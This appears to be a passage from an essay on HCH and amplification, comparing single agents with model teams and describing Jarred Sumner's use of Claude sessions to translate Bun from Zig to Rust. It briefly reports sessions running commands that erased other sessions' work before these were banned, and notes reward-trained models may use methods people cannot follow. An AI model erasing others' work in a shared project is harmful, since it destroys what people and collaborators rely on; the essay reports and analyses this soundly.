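One agent may be able to take over a team's specialised roles. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces the roles with a library of written skills and has one agent pick the ones it needs. The agent performed about as well as the team and used far fewer tokens. Once the library passed a certain size, the agent began to choose badly, mainly because it confused similar skills. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped. A long manual for HCH could have the same problem.

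These comparisons test a kind of ample-time standard, because the single agent gets all the time the team would have used. Their tasks mostly fit within what one agent could read. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, each question came with 6 to 11 million tokens of documents, while GPT-5 could take in only 272,000. GPT-5 alone scored zero, and the recursive system with one level of calls scored 91.3%. But an ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in files scored 94.0%, so even there the essential step was keeping the text outside the model.

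### Moving Bun to another language

Programmers now use many model sessions together on real projects. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account isn't neutral.

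Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other sessions went through the program and listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. All the translators worked from these two documents. For each file, one session wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. Sumner tried this on three files before doing the rest.

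The first full attempt went wrong within about two minutes. All the sessions were working in one copy of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or erased changes, including other sessions' changes. Sumner banned these commands, then set up four copies of the project with 16 sessions in each. Ought's unchangeable pointers prevent this kind of conflict in a tree, but these sessions couldn't stay separate for long because the program eventually had to work as a whole.

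The reviewers saw only the changes to the code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code sent another program a request to close a connection, then released memory that the connection was still using. That memory would have been released again when the connection closed. The code looked plausible and passed Rust's automatic checks, but a reviewer found the fault. The narrow view may have helped here because the reviewer had no reason to defend the writer's plan, whereas Ought's judges often failed because they saw too little.

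After the sessions had translated all the files, no part of the program worked yet. Further workflows corrected the errors that Rust's compiler reported, then got individual commands running, and finally worked through Bun's test suite. The suite's million or so checks are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the old and new programs and catch differences in behaviour. When a kind of mistake recurred, Sumner changed the workflow that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later found signs of the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

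The project shows that sessions that each handle a small part can together get through hundreds of thousands of lines of work. But its starting point was very favourable, because the old program already contained a solution to every design problem and was divided into files averaging about 370 lines. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong, whereas nobody in HCH sees the whole process.

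### Why model trees don't settle the question about people

In some ways, model calls are a better test of HCH than Ought's volunteers were. The same model can answer at every node, and calls don't accidentally carry over information from other parts of the tree, whereas participants in the claim-tree study might have remembered what they saw elsewhere in the tree. Researchers can also rerun the same tree with one setting changed.

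But a model starts each call with far more knowledge than any person has, including calculus and many ways to train neural networks. Its success therefore wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's question about workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic. The limit on text removes knowledge of the particular task, but not what the model learned in training.

The successes and failures of model trees don't carry over directly to people, partly because a model call is a short session only in a loose sense. GPT-5's input limit of 272,000 tokens is about 200,000 words, which would take a person 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Even when a single model beats a team of models, people working for ten minutes each might still gain from splitting the same task, because none of them could read all of it.

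Christiano's original plan relied on imitation, but developers also reward today's models for getting results. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rewarded a small model for correct answers on a long-text task, and it learned to handle texts many times longer than those it had trained on. A model trained this way may split problems in ways no person would think of, or solve a subproblem by a method no person could follow. Its performance then shows what the model can do in a tree, but a tree of people might do better or worse. Such a tree's success also gives less reason to expect safe behaviour than Christiano hoped imitation would provide.

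Sessions in working systems also share much more than questions and answers. Bun's sessions shared guides, code and a test suite that could reject a bad result however convincing it looked. Strong HCH allows shared memory, but it doesn't provide a million ready-made checks. A city council choosing between two transit designs, for example, has no test suite to run before it builds one.
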